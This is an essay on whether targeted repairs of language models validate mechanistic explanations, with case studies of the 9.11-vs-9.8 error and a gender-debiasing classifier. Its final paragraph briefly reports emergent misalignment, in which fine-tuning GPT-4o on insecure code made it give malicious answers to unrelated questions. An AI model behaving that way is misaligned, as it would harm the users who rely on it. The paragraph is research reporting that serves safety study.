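# Does fixing a model show that we understand it? Targeted repair as a test of mechanistic explanations

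## Repairs, explanations and ways to intervene on a model

A neural network learns its behaviour from data. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained model follows to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps from the model's internal states and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It mainly produces mechanistic explanations, which identify the internal parts of a model that produce a behaviour and describe how they do it.

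Researchers often support an explanation of a model's behaviour by using it to change the model. If they think that certain neurons lead a language model to rank 9.11 above 9.8, they can switch those neurons off and see whether the model now gets the order right. A repair is a change, based on an explanation, that is meant to correct an error or to steer or remove a behaviour. Researchers disagree about how strongly a successful repair supports the explanation behind it.

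The dispute is partly about what understanding means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. By that definition, a working repair counts as understanding if the knowledge of the mechanisms behind it is correct. A repair that works for some other reason achieves a practical goal but doesn't meet the definition, because its success doesn't come from such knowledge.

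### Inside a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken to a shared memory. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

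h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each step only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus all earlier contributions. This lets researchers split a model's computation into the contributions of individual components, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The split is approximate because the equations leave out a rescaling step.

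Attention heads carry information between token positions. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can bring information about the Colosseum to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) work on each position separately and consist of neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a neuron as a pair of weight vectors. One determines when the neuron becomes active, and the other is what the neuron then adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary.

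A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for directions. A concept may correspond to a vector v in the space of activations, and the product v·h then measures how strongly the concept is present. The word "feature" covers both cases, a neuron or a direction that researchers take to stand for a concept. To find directions in bulk they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites h as a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. Training minimises

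‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second pushes most strengths towards zero.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a task. The best-known example completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of C also encodes that B came before it. A later head, the induction head, uses this information to attend from the second B to C, and raises C's score as the next token.

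### Ways to intervene

To measure an intervention's effect, researchers pick a number M, such as the logit of the right answer, and subtract its value in the changed run from its value in the normal run. Interventions differ in the change they make.

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of a model with the corresponding state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one MLP, then runs the Colosseum prompt with that output pasted in and records how the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where information about the landmark matters. The method detects only what differs between the prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so patching does not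 reveal a component that tracks the language of the text.

What patching shows also depends on its direction. Pasting states from a run with the right answer into a run on a corrupted prompt shows which states suffice to restore the behaviour, and pasting the other way shows which states are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because its saved state already includes the head's contribution. Corrupting parts one at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are all necessary. If instead either of two parts can produce the answer alone, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one changes nothing.

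Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning in the network. To ablate a direction r of length one, researchers subtract the part of the stream h that lies along r, which leaves h − (r·h)r.

Steering adds a vector v to the model's activations h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. Adding this vector makes refusals more likely. Researchers can also clamp a feature, which means holding it at a fixed value.

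Weight edits change the model itself by replacing a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a 2022 method for rewriting single facts, uses patching to find the MLP that matters most for a fact, then adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to that MLP's output weights. For an input k, the edited matrix returns Wk + a(b·k). The edit adds the vector a in proportion to how far k points along b, and does not change the output for inputs at right angles to b.

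Targeted fine-tuning resumes ordinary training on a chosen subset of weights w and freezes the rest. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where L measures the error on examples of the wanted behaviour and η is the step size.

Patching, ablation and steering act on a single run, while edits and fine-tuning persist. Zhang and colleagues note that diagnosis and repair can use the same operation, such as zeroing a head either to find out whether it matters or to suppress what it does. A single measurement can then be both the evidence for an explanation and the test of the repair based on it, and it should count only once.

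### Four claims behind one success

When a repair works, its makers may have any of four claims in mind:

- Control: changing this part changes the behaviour.
- Localisation: the behaviour resides in this part.
- Mechanism: the unmodified model computes the behaviour in this way.
- Diagnosis: this is why the model erred.

An invented case shows how the claim of control can be true while the other claims are false. A model adds up three contributions and answers "Rome" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. The first contribution comes from a set of MLPs that look up landmarks. The second comes from an attention head that copies the city of any landmark mentioned earlier. The third comes from neuron N, which activates in texts about Roman emperors and stays at zero for landmarks. After a sentence about the Louvre, the model places the Colosseum in Paris. Researchers notice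 that N favours "Rome", suppose that it stores the location of Roman landmarks and failed to activate, and clamp it to +4.

| Prompt and intervention | Lookup | Copying head | Neuron N | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | Rome |
| Same, after a sentence about the Louvre | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1 | Paris (error) |
| Same, with N clamped | +2 | −3 | +4 | +3 | Rome |
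| Same, with the copying head ablated | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | Rome |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in", with N clamped | −2 | 0 | +4 | +2 | Rome (new error) |

The repair succeeds, so the claim of control is true. The claim of localisation is false, because ablating N would not change the model's output on the plain Colosseum prompt. The claim about mechanism is also false, because the unmodified model finds the city through the lookup. N is a dormant pathway, meaning that it can change the output but the model does not normally use it for the task. The diagnosis is wrong too, because N is equally inactive when the model answers correctly. The copying head caused the error, and ablating it works equally well on this prompt.

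Other tests address the stronger claims. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a set of parts as the share of performance that disappears when researchers ablate it, and its sufficiency as the share that survives when they ablate everything else. N's necessity for landmarks is zero. Real circuits seldom do well on both measures while staying small, and according to the survey they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. To test a mechanism, researchers swap internal states between inputs and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If N stored locations, moving its state from the Colosseum prompt to the Eiffel Tower prompt should change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", but the swap would have no effect because N is at zero in both prompts.

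Published work does not always distinguish between changing a behaviour and finding the mechanism behind it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching identifies a "control handle" but leaves open whether other pathways would work as well. For example, making refusal more likely by changing a layer's activations shows that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that the wording of roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

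### How much a success counts

The weight of a successful repair depends on how surprising the success would be if the explanation were false. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads

odds after = odds before × P(success if the explanation is true) / P(success if it is false).

As an invented example, suppose a repair would work 90% of the time if the explanation behind it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. A successful repair then multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 90/70, or about 1.3, which raises a prior probability of 20% to about 24%. If the repair would still work 90% of the time under a true explanation but only 5% of the time under a false one, success multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the 20% to about 82%.

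Philosophers of statistics call this principle the law of likelihood. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases the philosopher Ian Hacking's version as saying that data support one hypothesis over another whenever this ratio exceeds 1. Hacking later doubted that a given ratio means the same amount of evidence in every application, so a ratio of 18 may be stronger evidence in one experiment than in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, likelihoodists compare hypotheses only where the probabilities are completely objective. Repairs rarely meet that standard, because "the explanation is false" covers many possible situations, and the probability of success if it is false is an average over them, weighted by how plausible each one is.

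The ratio also depends on which claim we are testing. Clamping N would give "Rome" whether or not N stores the locations of landmarks, since N raises the score of "Rome" either way. That success therefore has a ratio near 1 as evidence about the mechanism.

### Matched controls

Researchers estimate the second probability with a matched control. They apply the same kind and size of intervention to parts of the model that the explanation does not name, and count how often it works.

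The size of an intervention can mean the number of parts it changes or the strength of the disturbance. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a control matched on strength. The experimenters build a control set by adding other SAE features in random order until their joint contribution to the residual stream is about as large as that of the features under test, and then ablate the set. Since the two ablations remove roughly equal amounts, any remaining difference in effect comes from which features they remove.

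In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers looked for a direction behind an unwanted response mode, "derailing", and removed it at all 80 layers of a model. In two runs of 50 completions each, the untouched model derailed 21 and 23 times, and the model without the direction derailed 9 and 5 times. Removing a random direction of equal length changed the wording of 42 and 44 completions but still left 19 and 23 derailments. Over both runs, removing the chosen direction reduced derailments from 44 to 14, while removing the random one reduced them to 42.

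Random controls can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, a random direction shifted the measured behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The chosen direction still moved the behaviour 18 to 34 points away from the random control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random disturbances push some models noticeably from Chinese towards English. A repair therefore has to outperform its control, not just the untouched model.

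Even a good random control tests only one rival explanation, that any disturbance of that size would work. Researchers seldom choose the part they repair at random. They search for parts with large effects, and this search finds parts that can change the output whether or not the model normally uses them. In the invented case, clamping random neurons would almost never produce "Rome". Researchers using this control would therefore estimate the second probability at perhaps 5% and the ratio at 18, even though the explanation is false. In a harder control, they would run the same search among parts that the explanation does not name and use the one with the largest effect.

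### Three views of repair

Researchers disagree about how high that second probability usually is and whether it matters. Some think repair is a good test of an explanation, because a false account would seldom lead anyone to the change that fixes the fault. Others think repair shows only that we can control the model. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) states, "Control success alone cannot identify an internal circuit". Still others take the pragmatic view that a repair should be judged by its results, whether or not it explains anything.

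## One arithmetic error and two successful repairs

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model that Meta released in July 2024, often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Writing 9.8 as 9.80 makes the mistake clear. 9.11 does come after 9.8 when the two are dates, software versions or chapter-and-verse references, and 11 is larger than 8, so the error had several plausible explanations before anyone looked inside the model. Two groups have since done so, and each found a change that corrects the answer, but their explanations have almost nothing in common.

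### Neurons for Bible verses and dates

In October 2024, Kevin Meng, Vincent Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, published a demonstration of an interface called Monitor. It uses a database that describes each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another AI model wrote the descriptions by guessing what each neuron responds to, based on data about that neuron. When Llama answers a question, Monitor ranks neurons by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the output, and groups neurons with similar descriptions. An automated "linter" then flags groups that look out of place.

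For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the suspicious groups concerned the September 11 attacks, Bible verses and dates. This suggested that the model was treating the numbers as references, such as chapter and verse, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. To test the idea, the researchers compiled 1,280 comparison questions, set 500 neurons to zero and counted the right answers.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
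|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set | 77% or 79% (the write-up's text and table differ) |

With 1,280 questions, the sampling error on each of these figures is a little over one percentage point, so the gain of 21 points, or about 270 more right answers, is not luck. But of the roughly 576 errors the original model made, about 307 remain after the Bible-verse neurons are removed. If confusion with verses were the whole cause, and these neurons carried all of it, accuracy should have come much closer to 100%. The neurons for dates and September 11 matter even less. Removing them as well adds only one to three points, which is hard to tell from noise.

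The random control is also weaker than it looks, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given prompt. Zeroing 500 random ones, about 0.1% of the total, may therefore remove very little. If so, we should expect an accuracy of 54–57% whether or not Bible verses have anything to do with the error. A harder control would be to zero the 500 neurons with the highest attributions among those whose descriptions concern something other than Bible verses.

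The researchers offered three other readings of their result. One was general distraction, meaning that the model may do better when fewer irrelevant concepts are active, whichever concepts they are. An anecdote points the same way. A reader who commented on Transluce's founding letter had asked the model how many r's there are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed groups of neurons about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. The reader suppressed them and the model answered two. That is a single question with no control, but it shows how easily a user can produce a tidy explanation by suppressing an off-topic group of neurons and, if the answer improves, naming that group as the cause.

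Another reading was that the neurons have several roles. A description covers only part of what a neuron does, so one labelled as being about verses or dates may also take part in arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives some support for this. It traced most of the important computation in Llama-3.1-8B's layer-18 MLP during addition to 28 neurons. The neurons that the same layer uses for cyclic concepts, such as hours of the day, were a subset of those 28, with one exception. Someone who saw only the prompts about time might well have labelled them "clock" neurons. If the Bible-verse neurons also have several roles, zeroing them could change how the model handles digits for reasons unrelated to verses.

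The last was overfitting. The researchers used comparison questions both to find their neurons and to score them, without holding any out for testing. A set of neurons chosen this way can raise the score for reasons unrelated to its label.

*LLM arithmetic* (2025), a blog post about models that get 3.9 − 3.11 wrong, leaves out these caveats. It says "we already know why" the models fail: the numbers push them into a "basin" of dates and Bible verses. The post does test this explanation. It predicts that writing the problem in TeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, will help by signalling that the problem is maths, and every model the author tried then got it right. But TeX changes the prompt's format as well as its apparent subject, so the result would fit equally well if the format caused the error and dates and Bible verses had nothing to do with it.

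### Attention copied from a correct run

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, looks for the cause of the error in the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always answers the question about 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly when it is in the model's chat template, which uses special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. The model always answers correctly when the same question is in plain text followed by the word "Answer". The numbers are the same in both prompts, so something about the format must determine whether the model answers correctly.

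Sandoval ran the plain prompt, saved the output of the attention heads in layer 10 (of 32), and pasted it into a run on the chat prompt. The model then answered 9.8 in all 1,000 trials. Replacing full layers or single heads did not work. Sandoval next pasted in only some of layer 10's 32 heads and reported a strange pattern. Any eight or more of the sixteen even-numbered heads repaired the answer, but seven or fewer never did, and neither did any combination of odd-numbered heads. Replacing only part of the attention pattern produced a similar cut-off. It never worked below 60% and always worked at 60% or above. Sandoval concludes that even heads handle numerical comparison while odd heads "serve incompatible functions".

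Sandoval's thousand trials, all successful, repeat a single computation. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always outputs the highest-scoring token, and fixed the random seeds, so the same prompt with the same intervention gives the same answer every time. The confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% that Sandoval reports therefore measures only how reliably the computer repeats that computation.

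Sandoval tested the repair on five pairs of numbers. The model got only two of them wrong to begin with, and the repair corrected one. The other, 10.9 and 10.11, still fails, which Sandoval attributes to how the model splits numbers into tokens. The total of four successes out of five in an appendix must include the three pairs the model already got right. So the evidence that this intervention fixes errors comes from one pair of numbers, whereas Meng, Huang and colleagues had 1,280 questions.

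Some details in Sandoval's paper are inconsistent. The appendices list nearly the same prompt, with the question after "Q:" and the reply after "A:", once as the format that always works and once as a format that always fails. The two versions differ by a line break, so either the line break determines the answer, which would itself be a finding, or one of the listings is wrong. The paper also reports error rates such as 95%, 85% and 25% for other models, each from ten runs of a single prompt at temperature 0. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, and ten identical runs can only give 0% or 100%. These inconsistencies don't prove that the repair fails, but they make an independent replication more valuable than usual. Nobody appears to have published one, and the paper seems to exist only in its first version, from August 2025.

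Even if the repair works exactly as Sandoval describes, the pasted state comes from a run that was about to give the right answer. By layer 10, the earlier layers have already processed the plain prompt, and the saved state includes whatever they computed. Restoring a late state can bring back an answer that was computed earlier, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example. The repair would therefore be likely to succeed under almost any account of how the model compares numbers, so the likelihood ratio for this particular account is close to 1.

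One way to find out what a copied state carries is to move it to a prompt that asks for a different operation. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests attention heads this way in three models of about the same size, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model here. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Quirke studied a set of heads that matter for sums with clock times. Restoring the clean state of the leading head after an ablation repaired 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction "add", moving its state from an addition prompt to a matched subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer did rise, by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the state came from a control prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, so the head was moving general context between prompts,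 not an operation. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring one head repaired 95% of the damage on questions about largest and smallest, but moving its state to another prompt likewise did not transfer the requested comparison.

Quirke adds that these failures do not rule out such an operation somewhere in the model. They do show that repairing a behaviour with a saved state is different from carrying a computation, and Sandoval demonstrates only the repair. A simple version of the missing test would paste the same layer-10 state into a chat question the model already gets right, such as 9.8 against 9.93. If the model switches to 9.8, the state was carrying an answer, whereas if it stays with 9.93, the state was carrying something more general, perhaps a better way of reading the prompt.

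### Even heads, odd heads and the number eight

The claim about even and odd heads goes well beyond the repair and is the hardest part to believe. An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so swapping head 4 with head 5, along with their weights, changes the numbering but not the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, this holds only for swaps within groups of four neighbouring heads, which share key and value weights, but each group contains two even heads and two odd ones. There is therefore no reason for training to sort functions by parity. If 16 useful heads were placed at random among 32, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones would be about one in 600 million. A mistake in the code that selects heads could easily produce this pattern, so a replication should check that code first.

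The word "any" is also a problem. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from sixteen, and 65,535 ways to choose one or more. Sandoval describes testing all 65,535 combinations for even and odd heads separately, with 50 trials each, which would take more than six million runs. But the same paper reports somewhat over 3,000 trials in total, enough for about 60 combinations, and four to five hours of computing time.

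If each pasted head adds its own fixed amount to the score of the right answer, the threshold of eight also requires the sixteen heads to be almost perfectly interchangeable. For every set of eight to succeed and every set of seven to fail, the eight weakest heads together must add more than the seven strongest. If the weak ones add 1 each, the strong ones can't average more than about 1.14. The sudden jump from 0% to 100% needs no special explanation, because at temperature 0 the answer switches abruptly even when the score climbs smoothly. This may also explain the cut-off at 60% of the attention pattern.

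Even without the parity puzzle, heads may be the wrong unit of analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that one function may be spread over several heads and one head may take part in several functions, so a regularity may appear only after the model sums their outputs. Finding that eight heads suffice to change an answer does not show that those heads compare numbers.

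As with the Bible verses, a later account exaggerated the claim. NYU Tandon's own news item, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, reports a "60% accuracy improvement", but 60% is the share of the attention pattern that Sandoval had to replace. It also says that the repair leaves overall performance unaffected, which Sandoval did not test.

### Other suspects

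Neither account addresses a simpler explanation, that the error comes from how the numbers are split into tokens. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, reports that models often receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9, without any influence from scripture or special heads. Tokenization can't fully explain the error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct if Sandoval's observation about formats holds, because the number tokens are the same in the prompt that works and the prompt that fails.

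The model may also make the right comparison and then fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 55% of these questions correctly, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, picked the larger number 95% of the time. The researchers warn that a probe shows what a state contains, not what the model does with it. Mixed notation is also a different task from comparing 9.8 with 9.11. But if the same gap between internal states and answers exists here, both repairs might work by letting the model use a comparison it had already made, and neither would show where that comparison happens.

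A third repair, in another model, points to exactly this kind of fault. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post that reports about 15 hours of research, examines Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT with questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?". On decimals of different lengths the model was right 100% of the time when the answer was yes and 15% of the time when it was no. Reading the answer off the internal states a few layers earlier gave 80–90% accuracy, so the author suspected that the last layer was adding a bias towards "Yes". To find the neurons responsible, the author scored each one by

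c = h(w·g),

where h is the neuron's activation, w is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and g is the direction in which the stream would have to move to raise the score of "Yes" over "No" fastest. A neuron is harmful if c is positive when the answer is no, or negative when it is yes. Ablating the 50 most harmful of the layer's 9,216 neurons improved accuracy considerably, and the trend was similar when the author chose the neurons on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. That is a check against overfitting that the Bible-verse experiment lacked.

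A bias towards "Yes" can't explain why Llama answers "9.11" to a question that offers no "Yes". The same error may therefore have different causes in different models, or even under different phrasings. Confirming an explanation in one model and one format doesn't show why language models in general answer that 9.11 is larger.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The Bible-verse account and the layer-10 account could both be true if they describe different stages of the same process. Heads in layer 10 could carry a trace of the chat format to the tokens of "9.11". MLP neurons in later layers might then respond to that mixture as they would to a verse or a date, and push the model toward the wrong answer. Pasting in attention from the plain prompt would interrupt this process at its start, and zeroing the verse neurons would interrupt it near the end.

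Sandoval's measurements give little support to this explanation. Using a copy of Monitor, Sandoval compared ten neurons that respond to "9.11" and found that the chat format changed most of their activations by less than 0.1. The most active one went from 1.68 to 1.80. If the chat format caused the error by activating verse neurons, some of these differences should be larger. Steering eight neurons towards their values in the working format also never corrected the answer. However, Sandoval selected those eight by how much their activations differed between formats, not by what they represent, and eight is few compared with the 500 that Transluce zeroed.

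The accounts differ on what should happen when the numbers or the format change. The number 9.73 is a useful test because it is smaller than 9.8 but makes no sense as a date and is unlikely to be a Bible verse, since few chapters have 73 verses.

| Change to the question | If the model reads verses and dates | If the chat format acts through layer 10 | If the model compares the last tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
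| 9.73 in place of 9.11, chat format | Fewer errors | Same errors | Same errors |
| Plain text in place of the chat format | Fewer errors only if the verse neurons quieten | No errors | Same errors |
| Verse neurons at zero, chat format | Far fewer errors | Little change, unless the neurons are part of the chain | Little change |

Existing results show that neither the format nor an association between 9.11 and scripture is sufficient to explain the error, so an explanation has to combine the two. Three of Sandoval's five pairs gave no error, so the numbers must matter as well as the format. The same pair gives opposite answers in two formats, so the association can't be sufficient either.

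One experiment would show whether the two repairs act on the same causal chain. A researcher would paste the layer-10 attention from the plain prompt into the chat run, as Sandoval did, while holding the verse and date neurons in later layers at their values from the failing run. If the error comes back, the attention repair works through those neurons, and each group has found a piece of the same mechanism. If the answer stays correct, the repair reaches the output by some other route, and the verse neurons are at most a separate influence or a dormant pathway. As a matched control, the researcher would repeat the test holding an equal number of other, equally active neurons at their values from the failing run. The test would also need to cover many pairs of numbers that the model gets wrong.

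## The case that repair tests an explanation

Both repairs of the decimal error worked, but together they still left its cause open. People who regard repair as a good test of explanations can accept this, because they are comparing explanations used for repair with explanations that nobody has tried to use. A large model has so many neurons and features that anyone who looks through the active ones will find a few whose labels suggest a story. More examples of the same kind add little support, since the researcher chose the story to fit such examples. Nothing bad happens if the story is wrong, but a researcher who uses it to predict publicly which change will remove a fault, and what that change will leave alone, can be shown to be wrong.

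### An engineer's argument

In the twelve-post series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper saw a large gap between the amount of interpretability research and its use on real problems. Casper thought the field's biggest problem might be a lack of good evaluation, because researchers too often stop once a description seems right. Casper wanted them to test explanations on tasks that matter to engineers: predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs, guiding an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended, or replacing the model with a simpler program that does the same job.

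A parable in the series starts from a real fault that users found in 2015, when a Google photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes an account with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher makes the edit she recommends, the classifier starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about the inside of networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people and suggests adding more. Retraining mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

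Casper's moral is that engineers should not prefer a difficult method to a simple one that works. Alice's part of the story is more relevant to what repair can test, because one attempted repair exposed a mistake that five kinds of evidence had not. The edit made "human" a more likely answer for every face, so Alice had probably found something that shifts the boundary between the two classes, not the part that tells them apart.

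A working repair isn't always evidence for a mechanistic explanation. Bob had no such explanation, so his successful fix can't support one. It instead supports the diagnosis that the model erred because of a gap in its training data. Google's actual remedy supports even less. As of 2018, the company had stopped its software from labelling anything as a gorilla, which removes the fault whatever its cause but also prevents the software from labelling gorillas correctly.

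### Concreteness and validation

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) turn a similar complaint into a standard for research. They call work actionable if its findings guide decisions outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made, and they rate it on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. They rate model-editing methods such as ROME high on both scales and early circuit studies low on both, though they value the circuit studies as groundwork. Transluce's repair of the decimal error would score well on concreteness but less well on validation, because Transluce did not test it on held-out questions.

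Work can rate highly on both scales even if its explanation is false, because validation concerns how useful the action is. In the invented Colosseum case, clamping neuron N was concrete, and it worked. Orgad and colleagues therefore add separate criteria for work that changes a model's output. One is faithfulness, which means that intervening on the parts an explanation names should change the target computation as predicted and leave unrelated behaviour intact. For example, if researchers think they have found the component a model uses to compare items when it sorts a list, they should be able to intervene on it to make the model swap two particular items in its output. The proposed part should also explain the behaviour better than other parts do, and the finding should carry over to other inputs, training runs and models. Another criterion, which concerns practical value, is that the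 method should beat prompting or fine-tuning.

### What makes a repair a hard test

Several requirements make a repair less likely to succeed under a false explanation. Researchers should choose the change before they see its effect. Someone who tries a thousand changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, should expect to find one that works. The change should remove the fault without altering other behaviour, and it should work on data that wasn't used to choose it. Finally, it should work in both directions. If a feature causes a fault, removing it should fix a faulty model, and adding it to a working model should produce the fault.

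A repair that meets all these requirements supports an explanation much more strongly than one that only removes the fault. As an invented example, suppose that under a false explanation a repair has a 50% chance of removing the fault, then a 40% chance of sparing other behaviour, a 70% chance of working on new data and a 20% chance of working in reverse. All four happen 2.8% of the time. If a true explanation gives each a 90% chance, all four happen 66% of the time. Passing all four then multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by about 23, compared with 1.8 for removing the fault alone.

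However, the later figures have to allow for the earlier successes. Clamping neuron N to −4 would move the Colosseum to Paris, so N would pass the test in both directions even though it is a dormant pathway. We can tell that it is dormant only because clamping it also affects the Eiffel Tower, which is a failure of specificity.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a problem in which only the meaning of features could guide the repair. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using the internal states of Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession therefore predicted the labels equally well, and which one the classifier should use could not be determined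 from the labels.

Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), begins with a search for SAE features that affect the classifier's loss m. Switching off every feature in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect of setting a feature of strength f to zero as

−f · ∂m/∂f,

with the slope averaged over ten points between f and zero. The search produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and at the words whose probability it changed. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

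| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated by measured effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated by measured effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
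| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. At 50% the answer carries no information about gender. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

The researchers made the test harder by retraining the trimmed classifier on the original data, in which gender still predicted every label perfectly. If much information about gender had remained elsewhere in the classifier's inputs, the classifier should have learned to use it, and gender accuracy should have risen. Instead it fell from 54% to 52%. This is good evidence that the classifier's reliance on gender was located in the features the researchers removed.

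The repair also supports the claim of control and the diagnosis that the classifier erred because it used gender. However, Marks and colleagues had built this fault into the data and knew what kind of thing to look for. The repair provides little evidence about mechanism, because any account in which these features carry gender predicts the same result, however the classifier combines them. The researchers also did not run the repair in reverse by adding gender features to a classifier trained on balanced data.

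The human judgements seem to have mattered. When the researchers instead used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features with the largest effect on gender accuracy, profession accuracy was the same but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. None of the main comparisons removes 55 of the 67 features at random. On average, random removal would take out 45 of the 55 irrelevant features and 10 of the 12 relevant ones, so it should both reduce the use of gender and make the model worse at classifying professions. If profession accuracy still rose by 27 points, the judgements would have contributed little.

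*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) later reported a similar control using ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. The experimenters fine-tuned the model and blocked either features related to mortality or an equal number related to artifacts in the data. Blocking the artifact features improved predictions, and blocking the mortality features made them worse. One possible explanation Transluce gave for its own repair was that blocking features merely reduced distraction. If that were the explanation here, both changes should have helped. However, the control matched the number of features but not how strongly they were active.

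### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The other well-studied repairs concern a fault that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In 2025, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

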